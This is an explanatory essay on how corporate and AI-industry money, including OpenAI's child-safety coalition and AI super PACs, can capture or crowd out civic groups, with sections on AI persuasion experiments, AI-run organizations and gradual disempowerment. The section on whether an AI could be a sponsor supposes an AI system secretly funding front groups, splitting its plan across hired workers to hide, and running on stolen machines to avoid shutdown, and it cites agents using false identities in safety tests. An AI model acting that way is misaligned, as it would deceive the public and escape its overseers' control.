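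Coalition members and an OpenAI executive responded by telling the Standard that they were fighting for the strictest law in the country on AI and child safety, according to a French account, *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Their response explains the coalition's aims but doesn't address the emails. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. Common Sense Media's closest thing to a reply is its January statement, since a group that wrote the measure itself can say that it was not a front for anyone else. OpenAI has since claimed a larger role, citing its own "leadership" on the act in a letter to Newsom supporting SB 1119, a later bill on young people and AI.

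Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website and told the Standard that it met the classic definition of astroturfing. The coalition also fits the definition of a front group, at least as it appeared to the recipients of those emails. The confusion Naím complained of occurred too. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a local television report that described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the coalition had existed before OpenAI got involved.

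It is much less clear that the coalition crowded anyone out, because opponents of the act kept organizing. In February the open-government group Common Cause (2026) published a letter from child-safety and civil society organizations setting out their concerns to four legislative committee chairs. Common Sense Media met the objectors that month, and the backers put the ballot measure on hold to negotiate with the legislature. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would have limited families' ability to sue.

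The greater loss probably came earlier, when Common Sense Media gave up its original measure. OpenAI brought that about without a front group, using lawyers to draft a rival text and enough money to make a contest look expensive. Common Sense Media may have made a good deal, since a merged measure funded by OpenAI was more likely to pass than a contested one. But the best-known child-safety organization was now campaigning alongside a company that other groups in its field wanted to regulate.

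### Paying a group that already exists

A reporter can look up when a new group was registered and who founded it. When a sponsor pays an existing group, outsiders have less evidence of the sponsor's role, and the sponsor benefits from a reputation that would otherwise take years to build.

The strongest evidence on what such payments do comes from American regulation. When a federal agency plans a rule, it publishes a draft, and companies, charities and members of the public can comment before it decides. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants that companies' charitable foundations had made to non-profits. These grants are legal and tax-exempt, but hard for an official reading the comments to trace.

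A non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company's foundation gave it money. Grantees' comments were also closer to the company's, on a statistical measure of text similarity, than other non-profits' comments on the same rule were. The agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the company's comment more closely when recent grantees had commented too.

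Shared interests could explain part of this. A drug company funds groups for patients with the diseases its drugs treat, and both would comment on drug rules even without a grant. The timing counts against this as a full explanation, because the shared interest should exist before the grant as well as after it. But the timing isn't conclusive, since a company that sees a rule coming might give money to a friendly group that was already preparing to comment.

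A grant can change what a non-profit says or just pay it to say more of what it already believes. Only the first is capture, but both mislead the official, because she counts one interest as two independent sources that agree.

The link to the final rule is the hardest to interpret because agencies use these discussions to answer comments, so an agency can repeat a company's vocabulary while rejecting its request. The study is good evidence that grants and comments are correlated, but weaker evidence that grants change the law.

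In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the same economists estimated that 6.3 per cent of giving by large American companies' foundations may be politically motivated, about two and a half times what companies' political committees gave in a year. By that estimate, well over nine tenths of this giving has no political motive, so a corporate donation is poor evidence that a company has bought a charity's opinions.

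These studies predate large-scale giving by the current AI companies, but researchers could study that giving the same way. OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profits in July 2025, while two state attorneys general were reviewing its conversion, which many California non-profits opposed. In December the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, named 208 groups that would share $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. The groups could spend the money as they liked, which limits the funder's control, but a group that hopes for a second grant may still hesitate to criticize OpenAI. Researchers could test for this by comparing how grantees' statements about the company changed after the grants with how unsuccessful applicants' statements changed.

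When Common Sense Media launched a Youth AI Safety Institute, the announcement included supporting statements from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and from an official of the OpenAI Foundation. Those statements don't show that either organization controls the institute. Its ratings of ChatGPT and Claude will be much better evidence of its independence, especially if some of them are low.

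### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-known historical account of funders steering a civic group is about the NAACP, the main American civil rights organization of the early twentieth century. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis calls it "movement capture" when private funders use their money to shape the agenda of a group that badly needs it.

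In its early decades the NAACP put much of its effort into stopping lynching and mob violence. In the 1920s, short of money, it turned to the American Fund for Public Service, often called the Garland Fund, which Charles Garland had started with most of his inheritance. Francis argues from both organizations' records that the fund's white leaders pressed their own priorities on the group and that the NAACP's focus moved from racial violence towards education. In 1930 the fund pledged 100,000 dollars for a legal campaign that came to centre on segregated schools.

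Funders didn't have to threaten the NAACP to change its work. A group that needs money proposes projects it thinks a funder will like, then hires people to carry them out. After a few years, its staff are experts in the funded subject.

The case can be interpreted in other ways. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the 1920s, also sat on the fund's board, so the NAACP could also influence the fund. Much of the promised money never arrived, because the fund's investments lost value in the Depression. The school campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional. Some NAACP leaders might have chosen to focus on schools without any grant.

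Even so, a good result doesn't refute the charge of capture, which is about who chose the aim. Black Americans who feared mobs more than bad schools lost part of their best advocate's attention, and they had no vote at the fund. We can't tell from this case how often this happens. Francis chose it because the records were rich and the stakes were high, and researchers are less likely to write about a funder that gave money and left a group alone.

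### Do rivals lose what a sponsored group gains?

Americans have given away roughly two per cent of national income for decades. This stability doesn't prove that charities can only compete for shares of a fixed sum, as people who worry about displacement usually assume. Giving could simply be growing with incomes, and we can't infer from the stable share what happens when one charity asks for more.

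The frequently cited *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) examines a different kind of crowding out, in which a government grant to a charity reduces private gifts to that same charity. Across more than 8,000 American charities, gifts fell by about 75 per cent of the grant. Almost all of the fall came from charities choosing to do less fundraising. Few donors seem to have decided that the grant made their gifts unnecessary.

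This finding helps to explain capture. Suppose a group raises 200,000 dollars a year from the public and then receives a grant of 100,000. If donations fall by 75,000, its budget rises to only 225,000 dollars, and the grant makes up 44 per cent of it. If the funder leaves, the group must rebuild a donor list it has neglected. Andreoni and Payne studied government grants, so the drop in donations could be quite different with a corporate sponsor. The finding is also no evidence that a grant to one charity hurts another. If anything, a charity that stops sending out appeals leaves donors freer to give elsewhere.

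In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) look more directly at rivalry between charities. They followed British donors around major disaster appeals to see whether the money came out of gifts to other charities. The appeals increased total giving, and largely changed when people gave to other charities rather than permanently reducing those gifts.

Deryugina and Marx found much the same in the United States when they studied how much people gave after deadly tornadoes in other places (*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, 2021). Donations rose by more than a million dollars for each death, with no measurable loss to charities in the donors' own neighbourhoods. At the usual level of statistical confidence, any loss was at most 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

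Both studies are fairly strong evidence that giving is not a fixed sum, but they concern disasters, which move people to give money they would otherwise have kept. An appeal from a policy group may not do this. The studies also cover households, while many advocacy groups depend on grants from a few foundations with set annual budgets. If a foundation has $5 million for technology policy and gives $1 million to a sponsored group, it has $1 million less for other groups.

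A rich sponsor may not compete for donations. OpenAI's coalition had 10 million dollars from the company, so it did not need to ask parents for 20 dollars each. It asked other organizations for endorsements, which are easier to exhaust than money because a charity will seldom endorse two opposed positions on one bill. Here too the loss was limited, since members could leave and at least two did. New groups could also enter. Fox News reported on a separate coalition, with conservative policy groups on its policy council, that expected to spend at least eight figures in a year on AI's risks to children and workers.

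Sponsors can compete for staff more directly. AI companies pay far more than charities do, and losing one employee would hurt a watchdog that has only three. Good counts of people leaving charities for AI companies are lacking, and some people move the other way. Michael Page worked at OpenAI before he campaigned with its critics, and people like him bring knowledge that a small group could not have paid for.

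### How much AI money there is

Few civic groups can match what AI companies and people with AI fortunes now spend on politics and philanthropy. The table lists some of the largest sums.

| Recipient | Who pays | Amount | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, a political committee | Investors and technology executives | More than 140 million dollars received | Donors' names, in federal filings |
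| Meta's committees for state elections | Meta | 65 million dollars planned, as the New York Times reported in February 2026 | Meta's role, in filings |
| Public First Action, which supports AI regulation | Anthropic, among others | 20 million dollars from Anthropic | Anthropic announced its gift; the group need not name other donors |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | 10 million dollars pledged for its campaign | OpenAI's role, in state filings but not in the outreach emails |
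| Recipients of OpenAI Foundation grants | OpenAI Foundation | 1 billion dollars pledged over a year | Public announcements |

Some of these amounts are pledges and others are money already received, and they pay for different things, so they are not comparable. Election committees mostly buy advertising about candidates, which takes no members or grants away from a tenants' union. Still, the sum pledged for the child-safety campaign is more than 130 times what The Midas Project, one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, said it received in a year.

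Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised it 50 million dollars. The New York Times reported at the end of September that he would not complete the gift (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). By then he had given 25 million, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by Garrison Lovely, a journalist critical of the AI industry.

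Leading the Future, as a super PAC, has to name its donors, but its sister non-profit, Build American AI, can keep its donors private. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread its message about the threat of Chinese AI. Lorenz learned of the campaign when an agency made her an offer.

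Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project later connected Build American AI to two accounts on the social network X that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent rhetoric, including a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, a sponsor's allies were impersonating its critics to make them look dangerous. Independent groups could lose credibility this way even if they kept all their donors.

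The extent of OpenAI's own support for Leading the Future is disputed. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said that Brockman gave in a personal capacity, that it did not direct the super PAC and that no outside group spoke for it. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in the group's day-to-day work, though the magazine reported that he had helped to set it up. Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but the company denied this. On this evidence, OpenAI executives helped to start the super PAC and one of them provided a large part of its money, but there is no proof that the company itself contributed.

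Lawmakers may not distinguish between an executive's personal donation and the company's own backing. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. An executive's donation can therefore give a group the company's influence even when the company disclaims the donation.

The June statement also said that OpenAI had not donated to super PACs or to "political candidates or campaigns", and that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing. It did not mention the California ballot measure committee that bore OpenAI's name as sponsor. Such a committee is not a super PAC, so the denial may be literally true, depending on what "campaigns" covers. But few readers would have guessed from it that the company had pledged $10 million to a political campaign five months earlier.

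OpenAI's employees mattered more than the statement. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and attributes Brockman's retreat to pressure from inside the company. A government that sponsors loyal groups can usually ignore objections from its clerks, but an AI company can't ignore its researchers as easily, because they are scarce and its competitors would hire them.

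### Open funding and concealed control

Funders disclose much of this money. Anthropic announced its own gift to Public First Action, so legislators who hear from the group can take the company's interests into account. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, which it described in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI has an interest in the findings, as it had in the child-safety law, but this time its funding is public and the researchers can contradict the company.

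A civic group that discloses its funders isn't always more independent than one that doesn't. An anonymous donor may set no conditions and never contact the group again, while a known sponsor can openly control a group through its board. The OpenAI Foundation is a funder with open ties of this kind to OpenAI. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs that AI may destroy* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to become a major philanthropic funder. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. A tenants' group that accepted a grant from the foundation would be taking money from a charity most of whose directors are also legally responsible for OpenAI's business.

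Disclosure filings can show who funded a group, but not whether the group could refuse its funder or how long it would last without the grant.

### The charge against AI-safety groups

Defenders of the AI industry make a similar accusation against the groups that want to regulate it. They say that AI-safety organizations, which worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, were created by a few rich donors and only look like a movement.

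Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as biased software. Some also thought that strict licensing would benefit the leading AI companies by keeping out smaller ones, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to shape regulation to its advantage.

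The programme's organizers answered that they did not tell fellows what policies to promote. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, publishes a database of its grants, so critics could trace its funding. Donors may simply have found people who already held these views. Researchers were writing about the dangers of advanced AI well before the field had much funding.

These answers address concealment better than dependence. A better test of dependence is whether the groups ever oppose the interests of companies close to their donors. In 2024 Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic declined to support the bill without amendments, and the legislature weakened it before Newsom vetoed it. So at least some safety groups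 asked for more than Anthropic wanted. This test is only partial, because Anthropic was not paying them and their actual funders may have been happy with the bill.

The groups' dependence on a few donors is a weakness, and it may get worse. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company's shares. If much of that goes to AI safety, the field will have far more money. A watchdog that criticized Anthropic would then be criticizing the company that made its own funders rich, even if none of them had asked it to keep quiet.

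## Organizations staffed or run by AI systems

A sponsor that founds a civic group usually has to pay people to run it, and they may quit or talk to a reporter if they dislike what the sponsor is doing. If AI systems did the work instead, the sponsor would save on wages and fewer people would know about its role.

The work of civic groups consists roughly of research, drafting, fundraising, recruiting, meeting officials, and turning people out for hearings and protests. AI systems can do much of the research and drafting, and in one large experiment an AI system beat professionals at a small fundraising task. They are much less useful for work that must be done in person.

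### Research and drafting

A tenants' association that wants to change a housing rule has to read the draft, find the clauses that affect its members, gather evidence and write a submission. Language models can do most of this reading and writing quickly. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can do several of these jobs in a row.

In 2026 the Human Rights Foundation, an American group that supports dissidents, began teaching them to use AI agents. According to its *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), dissidents could research and plan complex projects in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, at a cost of ten or a hundred dollars instead of ten thousand or a hundred thousand. These are round numbers from an advocate, and the foundation reports no comparison with the work of experienced staff. It also admits that the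 first agents were buggy.

Speed also helps less if someone has to check every fact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims that AI models made in thousands of conversations. Some models were more accurate on average than the people they competed with, but others were far less accurate. A small group depends on its reputation for getting things right, so it would still need someone who knows the subject to read the draft.

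### Persuasion and fundraising

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments mainly to find out whether AI systems could out-argue skilled people. The 6,923 online participants held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters, and the best canvassers and debaters could win prizes of up to £1,000.

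Compared with the control group, the survey workers moved participants' ratings by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 14. Debaters who came back after eight hours of coaching, with the AI system that had beaten them available for practice, moved ratings by 9.7 points.

Volume seems to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far participants' views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. In conversations like these, a group that checks its facts has little advantage over one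 that doesn't.

The fourth experiment used real money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and people who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

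That is a large difference, but the sum was very small. The participants were giving away a bonus from the study, which also paid them to have the conversation, and the canvassers were presumably more used to talking to people at their doors than in online chats. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

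The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can make a strong one-off appeal to someone who is already listening. But a group that depends on monthly donations has to find willing donors and keep them, and the experiment did not test whether an AI system could do either.

### Recruiting and meeting officials

Joining an organization takes more commitment than giving a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI systems persuaded people to sign petitions, but signing a petition takes far less time than running a food bank every Saturday. In that earlier work, fact-heavy conversations, which do the most to change opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

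An AI system can do much of the paperwork around a meeting with an official, such as requesting the appointment, writing the briefing and drafting the thank-you letter. The meeting itself is harder to hand over, because a councillor who talks to a tenant learns that she gave up an evening to come, and can ask what the damp in her flat is like. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers, and they warn that people may do better face to face or with an audience that already trusts them. A sponsor could hire someone to read out the AI system's briefing, but that person might struggle to answer questions about what living in the flat is like.

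### RentAHuman and paid crowds

Getting people to show up in person is the task that software is least able to do alone. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, promises to fill this gap by letting AI agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent or a person posts a task with a price, a worker does it and sends proof, such as a photo, and the site releases the payment.

Some of the jobs look a little like protest. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reported that someone was paid 70 dollars to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours in October 2026 with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The customer was actually Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try RentAHuman. Another customer, who gave no reason, paid nine euros for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Customers can also plan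 a "sign campaign" for busy street corners on RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*. A sponsor could put a slogan about a zoning vote on the signs.

The site's size is easy to overstate because its most prominent number counts sign-ups. In December 2026 the home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed jobs. The best available figure is the company's own count from March, when a co-founder put the number of jobs done at about 5,500 and the site had over 590,000 sign-ups, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). That is fewer than one job for every hundred sign-ups.

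Even the number of jobs on offer is doubtful. When researchers queried the site on 20 February, they found 303 public listings, while the home page displayed 12,049 "total bounties". *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) concludes that the larger number was probably a count of places for workers, since one listing can be for many people. Becher's figure of 11,300 active bounties in March may also be a count of places rather than listings.

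AI systems don't seem to be the main customers either. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. The 72 came from only 20 account names, and 404 of the 779 tasks had already been cancelled. Users or the platform choose the labels and outsiders can't check them, so the true share of agents could be higher or lower. But RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that humans post most of the listings.

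RentAHuman lets a stranger with a credit card hire someone to stand on a street corner, which companies could already do through event agencies. The service makes this more convenient, but it still costs far more than producing text. At Weiler's rate of $35 an hour, a hundred people holding signs for two hours would cost $7,000.

### Who gains from cheap labour?

If AI labour is cheap, small groups can buy it too. The Human Rights Foundation argues that they may even gain more than their opponents. Dictators already have public relations firms, investigators and banks, while dissident groups typically have none. An agent that can do all of this work passably therefore helps three people in exile much more than it helps a ministry.

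Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Inequality* that widely available agents could help grassroots groups draft proposals and run campaigns, but that a rich organization could run many more agents and use them to overwhelm public consultations. The foundation's argument is about having an agent at all, whereas a sponsor's advantage would come from having more of them.

An example with invented figures shows how large that advantage could be. An independent group has 1,000 hours of volunteers' time and 1,000 dollars a week. A sponsor has no volunteers but can spend 50,000 dollars a week. Both can buy extra hours of work at the same price.

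| Price of an hour of work | Independent group | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars, for human staff | 1,020 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1 dollar, for AI systems | 2,000 hours | 50,000 hours |

When work costs 50 dollars an hour, the group's volunteers give it about as many hours as the sponsor has. At one dollar an hour, the group has nearly twice as many hours as before, but the sponsor has 25 times as many as the group, whose share of the total falls from about half to less than 4 per cent.

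If an hour costs *p* dollars, the group has 1,000 + 1,000/*p* hours and the sponsor has 50,000/*p*. The ratio of the sponsor's hours to the group's is therefore 50,000/(1,000*p* + 1,000). As *p* falls towards zero, the volunteers' time becomes a negligible share of the group's hours, and the ratio rises towards 50, the ratio of the two cash budgets.

All this depends on an hour of AI work being able to replace an hour of a volunteer's time. Suppose instead that each hour of AI work is useful only alongside an hour of human work because, for example, someone has to attend the meeting that an AI system prepared a briefing for. The group can match its 1,000 volunteer hours with 1,000 AI hours at a dollar each. The sponsor has to pay 51 dollars for each pair of hours, 50 for the human and one for the AI system, so it can afford about 980 pairs. The two sides are roughly equal again, and cheap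 AI labour has about doubled what each can do.

Real campaigns fall in between. AI labour comes closest to replacing volunteers in written comments to officials, and it hardly replaces them in a crowd outside city hall. If a campaign depended on people holding signs, the sponsor's 50,000 dollars would buy about 1,430 hours at the Budapest rate, which is more than the group's 1,000 or so but far fewer than 50,000.

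The example also treats every hour as equally useful, which overstates the sponsor's advantage. AI systems may find everything worth finding in a housing rule in the first hundred hours of reading, so the next ten thousand would add nothing. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped less and less when the agents were very similar, because their work overlapped. But the example also gives both sides the same quality of AI system, and a rich sponsor could pay for better ones.

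The value of the extra hours also depends on what the two sides are competing for. A dissident group that needs a secure website and a readable annual report gains from cheap labour no matter how many websites its government has. But a group competing for one of ten speaking slots can become less likely to get one even as its own work improves, if its rivals improve more.

### What an AI-run group needs from the law

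Once a group takes donations, rents an office or hires anyone, it generally needs a legal entity to own things, officers to sign for it, a bank account, and someone to hold responsible if it breaks the law. An AI system can't supply any of these by itself. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up for RentAHuman to see how it worked, no legal system recognizes an AI agent as a person, so when an agent hires someone through the site, the contract must be with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform.

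The easiest way around this is to use an ordinary non-profit. American states generally require its directors to be human, and an American bank has to identify at least one person who controls the organization. Three people could meet these requirements and then approve whatever an AI system proposed. They would be breaching their legal duty as directors to use their own judgment, but a regulator would find this hard to detect from the minutes, which would show three people voting yes, as the minutes of many boards do.

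In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation", a company that replaces its workers with machines and its managers with computers, then buys back its own shares until it has no owners. According to JURIST's summary, he argued that outsiders would hardly notice the change.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that people could create a company controlled by software under existing American law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. One person founds the company and adopts an agreement that binds it to follow the decisions of a particular piece of software. She transfers some money to the company and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives her departure, it can own property and make contracts with nobody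 left to overrule the software.

Legal experts disagree about whether an LLC without members could survive. The model LLC law that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override that rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept his reading. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thought Bayern was right about the law and found this alarming, since criminals could use such companies and states that compete for company registrations might be slow to stop them. No court is known to have settled the question.

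The dispute matters less for a civic group than it might seem, because a sponsor who wants software to run an association can pay a human member to stay on and do nothing. That costs less than a lawsuit about whether the association exists.

Wyoming offers a legal form closer to what civic groups need. Since July 2024 it has recognized "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit associations", which are meant for groups whose members make decisions together through software, often by voting on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). Such an association can own property and go to court in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It must have at least 100 members, none of which can be an AI system, but some may be companies, which Wyoming law generally counts as persons. The association could leave its daily decisions to software, and its members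 could presumably vote to take them back.

Other states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine legislatures that had introduced or enacted such laws, starting with those enacted in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed one in March by 94 votes to 2. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports.

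The Regulatory Review's essay objects that these laws settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition is still coming out. Some legal scholars would instead let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, arguing that systems able to trade with people would have less reason to come into conflict with them.

A ban on AI personhood barely affects an AI-run group, because the legal person is the association, not the AI. Three human directors in Utah can still follow a program's advice. An Ohio bill would go further by denying AI systems legal rights as managers, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition*. That might rule out a company that names software as its manager, but it would be harder to apply to a human manager who repeats what the software wrote.

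### UFAIR's claimed AI members

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR), which campaigns for the rights of AI systems that might be conscious, is probably the closest thing so far to a civic group with AI members. Stanford CodeX's *United Foundation for AI Rights*, an entry in a legal technology directory, describes it as an active non-profit in Houston, founded in 2024. Al-Sibai's *New Group Claims AI May Be Aware and Suffering* reports that UFAIR considers itself the first rights group led by AI and claims to consist of three humans and seven AIs. One of the AIs, called Maya, contributes to many of the group's blog posts.

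Articles differ on the number of AI members. eWeek's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* gives nine, including a chief technology officer called Sanjay. The counts may differ only because the articles were published at different times, but the members are also hard to count. According to Al-Sibai, the AIs all run on one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, so a new member would need little more than a new conversation and a name.

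UFAIR told the Guardian that it formed at the AIs' request. eWeek reports that the idea came from conversations that Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, had with ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot may well have suggested the group to someone talking to it about AI rights. But neither article describes Maya spending money, appointing anyone or overruling Samadi. On this evidence, UFAIR is an AI-assisted group whose human leaders give titles to their software.

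The group's AI members also depend on a company that it might want to criticize. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, and restored it only after users campaigned for its return. A human rights group would be in an odd position if one company could remove most of its members with a software update.

### Could an AI system be the sponsor?

UFAIR's human founders chose to speak for AI systems. It would be more worrying if an AI system secretly founded or paid civic groups for reasons of its own, without a person directing it. No such case is known. To do this, the system would need money, a way to hide, and people who stayed loyal.

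An AI system might receive money as a gift. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, and the bot later held a cryptocurrency whose price traders had driven far higher. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, still looked after its accounts. An AI system could also earn money by selling software or research online, which would leave customers and payment records. If it stole money instead, the victims would have a reason to investigate.

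Hiding an AI system's role in an organization looks easier at first. The system could hire people through a marketplace that can't verify whether its customers are human. JURIST describes how an agent could split a plan to track someone's movements into small errands for different workers, none of whom would see the whole plan. A secret sponsor could do the same with a civic group by paying one person to register it, another to book a hall and a third to collect signatures. AI agents used false identities in some safety tests in 2026, but keeping up a false identity during a test is much easier than running a front group for years.

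But a civic group eventually needs people to do more than errands. They have to chair meetings, answer reporters and explain the accounts, and they would learn a lot about the group. They would also have legal control of it. Suppose an AI system gives an association $100,000 and the treasurer moves the money to her own account. A company that had given the money could sue her or call the police, but the AI system has no right to sue, and anyone it asked for help would want to know who it was.

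The treasurer could also tell a newspaper, which would probably pay attention. A steady salary would give her a reason to keep quiet, and some people might support the system's aims even after learning the truth, as UFAIR's founders perhaps would. Human sponsors of front groups rely on pay and sympathy too, but they can add contracts, careers and personal friendship, which a hidden AI system would find harder to offer.

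The system would also need a computer to run on. A company that hosted it could read its records and switch it off. A copy running on stolen or rented machines would be harder to stop, but it would still have bills to pay. For now, a human sponsor who uses AI systems to do the work is a much more plausible threat than an AI system that pays humans, because a human can already own a bank account.

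### Losing participation without a sponsor

People could also lose their place in civic life without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about society as a whole. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems come to do most of this work, institutions would have less reason to care what people want.

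This can happen without any person or AI system planning it. Each decision to replace a person with AI looks sensible at the time, and an organization that refuses may lose to one that doesn't. Economic and political losses can also reinforce each other. People who matter less to the economy have less influence over the government, which makes them less able to protect their place in the economy.

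A residents' association could go the same way on a small scale. An AI agent first takes the minutes, then writes the letters, and later decides which hearings are worth attending. When the treasurer retires, nobody takes over because the software does the accounts. Five years later, the association sends more letters than before, but few members could explain what they're about.

The Human Rights Foundation describes one version of an AI-staffed organization as progress. It imagines a pro-democracy group in Turkey with 20 employees and an "organizational brain", an AI system that collects staff updates and meeting transcripts, answers the leaders' questions and drafts the annual report. This could save a hard-pressed group days or weeks of work. But fewer of the 20 employees would learn how the whole organization fits together, and many groups find their next director among staff who have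 learned this.

This loss isn't crowding out, because no sponsored group causes it, but it could make capture easier. A group whose members can't run it without the software depends on the software's supplier, and a supplier with views on housing policy would not need to offer the group a grant to influence it.

Something like this happened in the United States long before AI agents. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the sociologist Theda Skocpol described how, from the 1960s on, associations with local chapters and elected officers gave way to professionally staffed organizations whose supporters mostly sent money. Ordinary people had fewer places to practise running organizations. But many of the new organizations were independent and effective, and they helped to win environmental and civil rights laws. So participation can shrink without anyone planning it, and the organizations that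 remain can still be valuable.

An obvious reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people who see this happening can stop it. If AI systems do what their users tell them, an association can tell its agent to leave the big decisions to a members' meeting, or stop using the agent. Many volunteers also come to spend time with other people, and would not want a program to take over events like a bake sale.

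The reply works better for some groups than others. A food bank that keeps its volunteers loses nothing to a rival that replaces its own with software. But a group competing to influence a federal rule may feel it can't wait for a members' meeting when the other side's AI agents can respond overnight.

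## Flooding official comment channels

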